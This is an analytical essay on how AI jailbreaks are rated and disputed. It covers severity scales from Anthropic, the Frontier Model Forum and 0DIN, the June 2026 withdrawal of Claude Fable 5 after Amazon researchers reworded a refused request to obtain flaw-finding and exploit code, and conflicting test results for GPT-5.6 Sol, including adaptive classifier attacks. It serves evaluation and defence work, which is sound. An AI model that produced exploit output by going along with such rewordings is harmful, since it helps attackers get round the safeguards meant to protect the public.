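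The institute didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A direct test would have several groups at each skill level attack the same network, some with an unrestricted model and some with only the usual tools. The model would probably help novices most, since they could achieve almost nothing alone. But a smaller improvement for experts might be more harmful, since experts can deal with human defenders and choose valuable targets.

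Another way to estimate uplift is to compare the strongest hosted models with models that anyone can download. In the British and American institutes' tests, the downloadable Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that could run code of the attacker's choice on the target, while leading US models often did. Jailbreaking a leading US model would therefore help an attacker who needs that kind of exploit a lot, but probably not one who only wants a phishing email.

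Many security practitioners have been sceptical that such results translate into more successful attacks. Vicens interviewed specialists for *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropics Mythos AI model overstated*, a Reuters article from May 2026, a month after Anthropic released its Mythos model. Isaac Evans, head of the security firm Semgrep, called the model a real technical advance but thought the public reaction went beyond what anyone knew about its practical effects. A researcher with early access said that AI had already been finding more bugs than people could handle, and that the hard part was checking and fixing them.

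Data on disclosed flaws support the claim that there are now more bugs to handle. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counts about 1,300 serious flaws disclosed by notable organisations in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Anthropic had given partners early access to find and fix flaws, so the increase may largely reflect defensive work. The count doesn't show how many of the flaws an attacker could have turned into working exploits.

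The practitioners' point about fixing is less reassuring than it sounds, because defenders have to check and repair every serious flaw, whereas an attacker needs only one that nobody has repaired yet. If AI speeds up finding flaws more than repairing them, attackers could benefit even though defenders find most of the flaws. Vicens also reports that Google had just detected the first known case of a major cybercrime group using AI to find a previously unknown flaw and planning to exploit it widely.

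*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues more broadly for caution about capability tests. It describes past AI abilities that attracted a lot of security research but never became practical threats, and recommends assessing an attacker's circumstances and the likely impact as well as the model's skill. This is still good advice, but the paper predates models that can break into a hardened network by themselves, and the sceptical remarks from May predate the two Astra models.

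### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Developers can't run a trial every time someone reports a jailbreak, so they need a quicker way to judge how serious it is. Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale after a dispute with the US government over a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. The scale has four axes, which are capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. Output gets the top score for capability gain if it matches a cybersecurity expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, and if its misuse would have severe consequences. Ease of weaponisation is scored as if the attacker already knows the technique.

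The capability score must account for reliability. Suppose a jailbroken model lists 100 possible flaws, of which 3 are real. An expert could test the list, but a novice might not know which 3 to pursue. Anthropic gives such a jailbreak a lower score because the attacker still has to supply expert judgement.

Skill at hacking and skill at handling language models are scored on separate axes. A jailbreak that produces an expert-level exploit but takes an AI specialist days to operate would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

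The sum of the four scores sets the minimum level, from 0 to 4. Reasons to raise the level include a single very dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to repair, and a combination with other known jailbreaks that makes the overall risk much worse.

Anthropic's example of how ratings change over time uses Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, software that many programs use to record their activity. An attacker could use the flaw to run code on someone else's server. *Lessons from Log4j* (Corbet, 2021) describes it as easy to exploit, present on servers all over the internet, and one of the worst flaws in some years.

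If a jailbreak had got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before anyone else had found it, a rater might have given it 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth because it finds only one flaw, 2 for ease of weaponisation and 1 for discoverability, for a total of 7. (These scores are invented.) The same output today would score 0 for capability gain, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

Under Anthropic's rules, a jailbreak with a capability gain of 0 gets level 0, and scoring stops there. Without that rule, it would still get 3 points from the other axes, even though it gives an attacker nothing new.

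The example also shows that the scale measures what the jailbreak contributes, which can differ from how dangerous the flaw is. A week after Log4Shell became public, huge numbers of servers were still vulnerable, but a jailbreak that only identified the flaw would have added little. A jailbreak that automated attacks on those servers could have scored much higher if no existing tool was as effective.

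### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the framework as strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. Both cover cyber jailbreaks and compare them with existing tools, and their four axes match closely.

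| Anthropic's axis | Forum's axis | Forum's score of 0 | Forum's score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | No better than existing tools | Similar to the model without safeguards |
| Breadth | Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to keep guiding the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
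| Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Requires heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The Forum scores each axis from 0 to 3, whereas Anthropic's capability axis goes up to 4. The Forum groups the first two axes as severity and the other two as likelihood, then combines the two groups into a rating from low to critical. It also gives capability gain a larger role, using it to set both a minimum and a maximum for the other scores.

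A simple sum would give strange results without such a rule. A well-known, easy-to-use jailbreak that works on everything but adds only slightly to what existing tools can do would get 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 10 points out of 12. A jailbreak that fully unlocks a dangerous new ability but is narrow, hard to use and hard to find would get 3. A gap that large would be hard to justify, even though the first jailbreak may well be more urgent.

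Two of the top scores are open to question. A jailbreak gets the top score for scope if it works in just two unrelated categories, such as finding flaws and writing malware, so the score can't distinguish it from a universal jailbreak that works in every category. The top score for capability gain depends on how the model performs without safeguards, while a score of 0 depends on other tools. A jailbreak could therefore qualify for both scores if it restored all of a weak model's abilities but added nothing to what attackers already have. The moving baseline suggests that it should get 0, but it would help if the Forum said so explicitly.

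The Forum says that a jailbreak with a score of 0 can still be harmful, but that a company should handle it through its ordinary policies and security procedures. For example, a jailbreak might help someone knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Criminals already sell that service, so the jailbreak would score 0 for capability gain unless it made the attack better than the ones they sell.

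Version 1.0 is a draft for discussion. According to Business Standard, the Forum is accepting comments until December 21, 2026, and plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks. The Forum advises against relying on the ratings in the meantime. It released the framework in its own name, and membership alone doesn't commit a company to using it. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in 2024, so the framework could eventually cover several of the largest developers.

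### Who decides the baseline, and who does the grading

Both scales depend on a comparison with existing tools, which people can make in several ways. A jailbreak that lets an attacker use Mythos 5's full ability to write Firefox exploits offers a very large gain over Opus 4.8, which rarely succeeds at this. But a rater might see no gain if another company's model could do the same work after an easy jailbreak and the rater counted that model as an existing tool.

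This creates a problem when several companies' models have similar weaknesses. Suppose three companies' models can all write the same dangerous exploit once jailbroken. Each company can point to the other two and give its own jailbreak a capability gain of 0. Each rating would be defensible, but attackers would still have an ability they would lose if all three companies fixed their models. One way to avoid this is to publish a second score that excludes other AI models with the same weakness from the comparison.

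The developer usually chooses the baseline and assigns the scores. Anthropic's rule against lowering the final level gives only limited protection, because a developer that wants a lower level can score the axes lower. Even honest raters may disagree. On the Forum's scale, if one rater scores every axis one point higher than another, their totals differ by 4 points out of 12.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that people will doubt the credibility of a scale owned by the companies it applies to, and suggests that an established security organisation such as OWASP take it over. The Forum's version makes it harder for one company to change the definitions to suit itself, but the Forum's members are AI developers. Outside testers already struggle to agree with companies on individual cases. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, by Gleave and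 co-authors, says that AI companies listen to reports from Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, but dispute how severe the findings are and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

FAR.AI also has an interest here, since it tests models professionally and benefits when people take its findings seriously. A good check on both sides would be for the developer and an outside tester to score the same jailbreaks without seeing each other's scores. Publishing both sets of scores would show how often they disagree and on which axis.

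For years, US government agencies used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, to decide how quickly to fix them. Resilient Cyber reports that the government has since replaced this approach with one that considers more context. A severe flaw that nobody is exploiting may be less urgent than a moderate one that criminals use every day. Jailbreak ratings could mislead in the same way, because neither scale has an axis for whether attackers are already using the technique.

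Resilient Cyber also recommends that ratings reflect where a company has deployed the model, because a customer-service chatbot can do less damage than an agent with access to critical systems. The deployment matters a great deal when an outsider hijacks someone else's agent, but less when users misuse a model themselves, because they can choose the most useful version and connect it to their own tools.

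### Rating biological jailbreaks

Anthropic's scale and the Frontier Model Forum's framework both leave out biology. The Forum's *Publications* page lists several papers on biological risk, on topics such as capability thresholds, safety evaluations and AI agents that use biological tools. None of the titles refers to a severity scale for jailbreaks.

0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, has a scoring system whose categories include chemical and biological threats and genetic manipulation (Thal, 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion*). Each category gets a score from 0 to 100 for how much prohibited content the model produced, and these scores feed into an overall score from 0 to 10.

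0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of companies affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.30 × share of subjects it works on + 0.30 × average quality of the content)

Quality here means how closely the output matches the prohibited content 0DIN is looking for. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 companies and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and has an average quality of 80%. It scores 6.95.

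The formula has no term for uplift. A jailbreak that works on every company, model and subject and produces full content scores 10, even if all of that content is in public textbooks. Another that produces a complete and accurate design for a new pathogen scores only 3.65 if it works on one of 5 companies and one of 10 models and can't be adapted to other subjects. The 0DIN score is useful for showing how widely a technique works, but a biosecurity team should not use it to decide which jailbreak to fix first.

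Adding capability gain to a biology scale would be hard because nobody can check it as quickly as a scanner checks for Log4Shell. The trial with 153 novices took a summer and still left a wide range of possible effects. As a practical substitute, outside biologists could compare the jailbroken answers with what a literature search and the best downloadable model provide. They could then estimate how much time the answers would save a novice and an expert, giving a range for each. Developers would have to keep the answers confidential but could publish the ranges.

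## Why was Claude Fable 5 withdrawn over a reported jailbreak?

In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 because of a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. Anthropic then took the model offline for everyone, less than four days after releasing it. The dispute led the company to draft its severity scale.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic said at launch that its outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak. In the system card, Anthropic called breaking the cyber safeguards extremely difficult but not impossible.

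Shortly afterwards, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful information from Fable 5 on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. The hacker posted screenshots and what were supposedly the model's hidden instructions. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that the hacker had only bypassed the model's own refusals, leaving the separate classifiers working. Anthropic also said that some of the answers didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information from public sources.

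The first part of that reply is plausible, since the classifiers run independently of the model. But outsiders had only screenshots, so they couldn't check which model had written which answer. Anthropic also defined a true jailbreak narrowly, as one that gives meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. By June 30, it was using the word more loosely and describing all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then as "minor".

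Meanwhile, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way to get Fable 5 to give cyber help it was supposed to withhold. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with people on several sides. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak, but also said he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's leading models.

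It isn't clear why Amazon was testing the model. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on it (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

The next day at 1 p.m., government officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the rule covered its own foreign employees, so it switched both models off for all users that evening.

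The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company that it needs an export licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreign nationals from every country. The letter didn't specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The essay also questions whether letting someone send prompts to a model counts as exporting it, since the user never receives the model itself.

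### What the Amazon report showed

The letter is public because Bloomberg obtained a copy, but it doesn't describe the jailbreak. Amazon wouldn't confirm that it had tested Fable 5. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Any details of the jailbreak therefore have to come from other people's accounts of the report.

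| Account | What the researchers achieved | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US officials | A workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model | Anonymous briefings |
| Anthropic, June 12 | A small number of known, minor flaws found | Public statement |
| Anthropic, June 30 | A number of flaws found, plus code showing how to exploit one of them | Public statement after about two weeks of review |
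| Katie Moussouris | Repairs to code with known or planted flaws, which people then turned into test scripts | A named expert's reading of the report |

The officials' version comes from Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. No official has given evidence for it on the record, and it conflicts with the accounts of the people known to have read the report. If it were right, the method would have been close to a universal cyber jailbreak. Fox Business also says five other companies found the workaround. Axios reports only that at least five other companies called officials, which doesn't mean each had found a jailbreak.

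Moussouris runs the security firm Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a request to look for security problems but accepted a reworded request for ordinary repair work. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

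She concludes that this was not a bypass, because defenders need a model that can find, fix and test flaws. Two days earlier, in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), she had described the same report in slightly more worrying terms, saying that the researchers were trying to get past Fable 5's guardrails and that people could turn the test scripts into proof-of-concept exploits. The two descriptions are compatible, because a script that checks whether a repair works often has to attempt the attack that the repair is meant to stop.

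Moussouris told The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic wasn't paying her, but Anthropic did choose her as a reviewer, so a second opinion is useful. TechSpot reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, also reviewed the research and agreed with Anthropic. The evidence therefore favours Anthropic's version of the basic facts, with one correction that Anthropic made itself. Its first statement mentioned only the discovery of flaws, but its June 30 account also mentioned the exploit code, which is the most serious part of the finding.

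### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publicly gave the government's side the day after the order. He said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the jailbreak posed no serious risk and had refused to fix it (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused, and that officials gave no details in their first call and only demanded that it take the model down.

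Both sides may be describing the same conversations. Anthropic said publicly that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, so it clearly resisted withdrawing the model. Resisting a recall is different from refusing a repair, but officials who had asked for a repair or a recall by mid-afternoon may not have seen much difference.

The two sides also disagree about what the government knew before the launch. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the government explicitly approved the release. In Axios' other account, a source close to the company made the weaker claim that the government had known about the release and hadn't objected. An administration official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. That is true, but Anthropic had openly said a jailbreak was possible,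 and the same complaint would apply to every leading model on the market.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Albergotti's source said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Some weeks earlier, the administration had threatened the company with export controls over a foreign organisation's access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Sacks denied that the order was connected to a separate dispute over the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's models.

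Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, was the most senior official to answer questions on the record. According to S&P Global (2026), he told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. He said that CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, does such assessments, but in S&P Global's account he didn't say what it had found. He also confirmed that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order, and said that the law didn't require such a review.

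### Does it matter that weaker models found the same flaws?

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its own tests, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. It also tried to reproduce the single exploit with eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight succeeded.

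This is strong evidence that the particular outputs in the report provided no uplift. An attacker could have got them from Kimi K2.7, which US export controls on Anthropic do not restrict. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but it named the models, and Amazon and the government had the report, so they could have repeated the tests.

Dozens of security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter, writing that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely good, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The signatories have experience with other models, so their letter is useful evidence about what those models can do. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because the signatories Moussouris mentions hadn't read the report.

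However, the comparison is limited because the researchers used known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves, and a weaker model could do well on those too. These models differ mainly in harder work, such as writing exploits for the Firefox browser.

A better test would apply Amazon's technique to Anthropic's Firefox tasks. If Fable 5 then succeeded about 9% of the time, like Opus 4.8, the technique would give users no more help than Opus 4.8 does. If it succeeded nearly 88% of the time, like Mythos 5, the officials' fears would have been justified. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't say whether anyone tried it on tasks that require such abilities.

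Anthropic also reports that the other models "could" find the flaws, but doesn't give success rates. Suppose, to use made-up figures, that Fable 5 finds a certain kind of flaw every time and a weaker model finds it one time in ten. Both could find the flaw, but in a single pass through 1,000 programs that each contain one, Fable 5 would find all 1,000 and the weaker model about 100.

The comparison with other models doesn't show how reliable the safeguard was. Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to recognise a risky task however the user words it, but in this case a request that failed when made directly succeeded when reworded. Anthropic says the task lay in the safety margin, so the technique never reached anything the safeguards existed to protect.

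That explanation fits the flaw-finding better than the exploit. Anthropic classes repairing known flaws as benign, but exploit development as high-risk work that the classifiers should block. Amazon's researchers seem to have started with a benign request and, in one case, ended up with an exploit. Anthropic calls the behaviour a borderline case involving only routine defensive work. The exploit may well have been harmless, but the safeguard was meant to stop the model from producing it.

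Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had got the model to produce, while officials seem to have been more concerned with what the model could do without its safeguards. One official told Axios that other companies' models weren't a comparable threat because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. On that view, any way around the safeguards of a Mythos-level model is alarming, even if it has produced only trivial results so far. That concern is reasonable and a good reason to investigate, but it is a weaker reason to withdraw a model within hours, before anyone has checked whether the same jailbreak can produce something dangerous.

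### How Fable 5 came back

Mythos 5 returned first, though it has fewer safeguards. On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use it again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. This sequence makes sense if the main worry was who could use the model. The department could name every organisation approved to use Mythos 5, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5, which relied on classifiers to prevent misuse.

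The department withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions after Anthropic* quotes Lutnick's explanation, which cites a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that a product reaches people who shouldn't have it. Fable 5 was back online on July 1.

By then, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier against the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may provide some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles other rewordings of the same request.

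The repair also has a cost, because the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many more. Even a low error rate would affect many people, since fixing code is one of the most ordinary things to ask of a model. Suppose that Fable 5 receives a million such requests, that attackers send 100 of them, and that the classifier catches 99 of the 100 but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would then divert about 10,000 legitimate requests, or roughly 100 for every attacker's request it stopped. (These figures are invented.)

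Fable 5 redirects blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws and reproduce the exploit. If the technique never unlocked more than that, the new classifier protects the public from very little. The classifier is worth its drawbacks only if the technique, or something like it, could have drawn on abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks, which Anthropic's comparison did not rule out.

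Moussouris had predicted that any repair would make the model less useful to defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that the new classifier did so, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. She also thinks that every US developer is now under pressure to adopt oversensitive safeguards. Anthropic later relaxed its safeguards somewhat in Fable 5.1, which accepts the kind of direct request for flaws in source code that Fable 5 had refused from Amazon's researchers.

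CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is a surprising verdict on the old safeguards, which were in place when CAISI's own department issued the order. But Anthropic only summarized CAISI's view, and didn't provide test results or say when CAISI formed it. "Extraordinarily strong" could also mean strong compared with other companies' safeguards, in which case the safeguards could still have had a particular weakness worth fixing.

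Anthropic also made new commitments to the government. It will give officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with the models' safeguards, and Anthropic staff will help them test. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response. It also promised computing power for government testing and round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting jailbreaks.

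Earlier access alone would probably not have prevented the June dispute. Anthropic says the government had already taken part in testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and the company had a testing partnership with CAISI. The promise to notify officials quickly deals more directly with what went wrong, because they heard about the jailbreak from Amazon's chief executive.

### Why a narrow finding had such large consequences

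Nothing in the public record from June contradicts Anthropic's claim, made at launch and repeated on June 30, that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had a method for one kind of task. Some officials described it as far more powerful, but they offered no evidence that it worked on many kinds.

The claim was of little use in the dispute because it was about how broad a jailbreak is, while officials wanted to know whether this one was dangerous. A narrow jailbreak can be anything from harmless to catastrophic. Anthropic later acknowledged that the industry had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

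The government's response didn't clearly match the severity of the jailbreaks. The UK institute's earlier cyber jailbreak of Fable 5, which worked on agentic tasks and appeared in the system card, sounds more serious than the one Amazon reported, which involved getting the model to find planted flaws. Yet the order followed Amazon's report.

A shared scale would have helped, but might not have settled the argument. Amazon's technique gets the lowest rating on Anthropic's draft scale because it has no capability gain over existing tools. But Anthropic wrote that draft after the dispute, and an official could have replied that the gain was unknown until someone tried the technique on harder targets. If the official had scored the gain at even one point, the rating would also have depended on how easy the technique was to find and use. Both sides would have needed the same test results to agree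 on a score.

In the week before Fable 5's return, the think tank CNAS proposed a way to get those results. CAISI and the National Security Agency would run a standing process to reproduce each newly reported jailbreak, try variations of it, test it on other companies' models and then rate its severity. In June, Anthropic published its comparison with eight other models 18 days after the order. Under CNAS's proposal, the government would have had its own comparison before deciding what to do.

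## How should conflicting findings about the same model be weighed?

Three seemingly contradictory results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 can all be true because they came from very different searches. OpenAI reported that the best universal jailbreak it had found now succeeded on 0% of tasks. FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks and found no universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing.

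### Three tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

| | OpenAI | FAR.AI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | One attack, already known to OpenAI | 1,500 static attacks | New attacks, developed over several rounds |
| Access | The company's own | What any paying customer sees | Classifier verdicts, monitor reasoning and exact policies |
| Task | Hacking tasks with hundreds of tool calls | Chat requests in five domains | Cyber requests, including long agentic tasks |
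| Date | Before launch, after a repair | The week after launch | Before launch |
| Result | 0% of tasks solved | No universal jailbreak | Universal jailbreaks in every round |

OpenAI's 0% result is the easiest to reconcile with the other findings because it covers only one attack, which OpenAI had already fixed the safeguards to block.

FAR.AI and AISI differ mainly in how they searched for jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, a kind of search at which AISI is especially good. AISI researchers developed one such attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

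Suppose one in 10 million static prompts would work on Sol (an invented figure). If FAR.AI sent 1,500 random ones, it would have a 99.985% chance of finding none that worked. A tester who can see how each classifier reacts could still find a working prompt in hours by improving a failed attempt one step at a time.

The tasks differed too. FAR.AI drew its 36 technical cyber requests from six subjects: stolen credentials, data theft, denial of service, malware, network intrusion and privilege escalation. AISI's jailbreaks helped with finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, which FAR.AI didn't list as separate subjects.

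OpenAI worked to stop each of AISI's jailbreaks before launch, so FAR.AI faced stronger safeguards than AISI did, and the last repair could have removed the last universal jailbreak. But a standard formula, the rule of succession, estimates the chance of another success as (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2). If AISI had completed four rounds, all successful (OpenAI says only "several"), the estimated chance of success in a fifth was 5/6, or 83%.

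The formula treats the rounds as alike, although both the safeguards and AISI's testers were improving. AISI also expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. OpenAI added a passage about automated red teaming to the model's system card on August 3, but as of late August the card's account of AISI's work hadn't changed since launch day, so the public doesn't know whether AISI has jailbroken the launched version.

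OpenAI seems to have improved the system around Sol much more than Sol's own refusals. When OpenAI tested Sol without the classifiers, it refused only 59% of a set of cyber jailbreak prompts. In another test of the model alone, with attackers who adapted over a conversation, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5.

In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. SecureBio sent these prompts to find out which requests the safeguards block, so the low refusal rate doesn't mean that anyone broke the safeguards.

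The conclusion depends on who is using the findings. For example, a company considering Sol can infer from FAR.AI's test that a customer who pastes in a published jailbreak will probably fail to get past the safeguards, but the company shouldn't promise anyone that Sol is impossible to misuse.

A regulator has to consider the most capable attackers, so AISI's finding should count for more. The regulator could reasonably ask for an AISI test of the launched version. The safeguards still have some effect, since hundreds of the attacks that failed on Sol worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

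An attacker who only copies other people's prompts is unlikely to succeed against Sol and would presumably try a weaker model. A skilled group would have reason to think the safeguards can be bypassed, but would have to find out how without seeing what AISI could see of the classifiers, and while using accounts that OpenAI can ban.

### How much a failed search counts

A failed search is good evidence of strong safeguards only if the same search would probably have succeeded against weak ones. Suppose that a model is equally likely to be fragile, taking skilled testers 10 hours to jailbreak on average, or robust, taking them 1,000 hours. (All the numbers in this example are invented, and the chance of success is the same in every hour.)

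If skilled testers find nothing in 40 hours, the model is probably robust. The chance that they find nothing is e^(−40/10), or 1.8%, for a fragile model and e^(−40/1000), or 96%, for a robust one. Dividing 96 by the sum of 96 and 1.8 gives a 98% probability that the model is robust.

If the testers had poorer methods, which took 200 hours on average to break even the fragile model, they would fail to break it within 40 hours 82% of the time. Their failure would therefore be little help in telling the two possibilities apart.

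| Evidence | Probability that the model is robust |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Skilled testers find nothing in 40 hours | 98% |
| Less skilled testers find nothing in 40 hours | 54% |
| Less skilled testers find nothing in 990 hours | 98% |
| Skilled testers find a jailbreak after 6 hours | 2% |

The less skilled testers would need about 25 times as long to provide the same reassurance, but a press release could describe either team's work as "40 hours of expert testing."

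The same method can combine conflicting results. If the skilled testers find a jailbreak after 6 hours and the less skilled ones find nothing in 40, the second result barely raises the probability that the model is robust, which is still only about 2%.

If two equally skilled teams get those results, the probability is 49%, about what it would be without any testing. But that pair of results would be surprising for either kind of model. A fragile model would survive 40 hours only 1.8% of the time, and a robust one would be broken within 6 hours only 0.6% of the time. More likely, the teams were testing different things, so it makes sense to compare their tests rather than average their results.

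By the same reasoning, FAR.AI's failure to jailbreak Sol is strong evidence that Sol is less fragile than Grok and Gemini, which FAR.AI quickly jailbroke with the same toolkit. The failure does little to rule out the kind of weakness AISI found.

### Seven questions to ask about a finding

It helps to ask these questions in order, because an early answer can make the later ones irrelevant.

1. Which configuration did the testers use? A model's name isn't enough. OpenAI released a second version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July one. Those two had the same safeguards, but many tests switch the safeguards off. In one of SecureBio's tests, a version of Sol without safeguards reliably got past a screening program for DNA orders, while the safeguarded version refused the task.
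2. What counted as success? It could be one forbidden answer, answers to most of a list, or a finished agentic task.
3. Who graded the answers? The finder, the developer and an outside expert may disagree, and software makes its own mistakes.
4. Was there a baseline without safeguards? If a jailbreak gets 6 correct answers out of 20, that is nearly a complete bypass if the unrestricted model gets 7. It is a partial one if the unrestricted model gets all 20.
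5. Has anyone else reproduced it? Someone whose method works 5% of the time has a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 tries, and one success is enough for a screenshot.
6. Does it still work after the fix, either in its original form or with small changes?
7. What did it add to what attackers could already do?

Checking whether the safeguards were on can be enough to tell whether a story is about jailbreaks. OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed the public internet during cyber evaluations run by outside groups. In AISI's evaluation, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do. The incident raises questions about how to contain such tests, but it isn't evidence that anyone can get past the classifiers.

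The questions about success and grading also help with an apparent conflict over Claude Fable 5. Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used automated attacks on Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and concluded that even the best-tested models can be broken reliably under sustained pressure. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of either model.

Franco's campaign made hundreds of thousands of attempts on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. If each request got 40 attempts, for about 313,000 in all, and each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the attacker would eventually get an answer to 33% of the requests. Someone could fairly call that model breakable, even though no single method would come close to FAR.AI's pass mark of 75%.

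With that many attempts, small grading errors also matter. If a grader wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes, as FAR.AI's software did, 313,000 failed attempts would produce about 7,200 false successes. Franco had three other AI models recheck every apparent success. If three graders each had that error rate and erred independently, a majority vote would leave about 490 false successes. Models often make the same mistakes, so the number would probably be higher.

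The date also matters. Fable 5 was available to the public for less than four days in June, when Franco's report came out, so the tests presumably came before Anthropic added a new classifier at the end of that month.

### The 30-minute jailbreak of Claude Opus 4.6

Some claims leave most of the seven questions unanswered. In a 2026 press release, *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes*, the Seoul security company AIM Intelligence says its testers got past the model's safeguards and obtained detailed instructions for making chemical and biological weapons.

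AIM's release doesn't say which configuration its testers used, including whether they worked through the app or the developer interface. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic released the model under ASL-3, one of its stricter sets of protections. Anthropic's measures for ASL-3 models include real-time classifiers, later monitoring and a bug bounty. The classifiers should have screened any instructions for a biological weapon, but AIM doesn't mention them.

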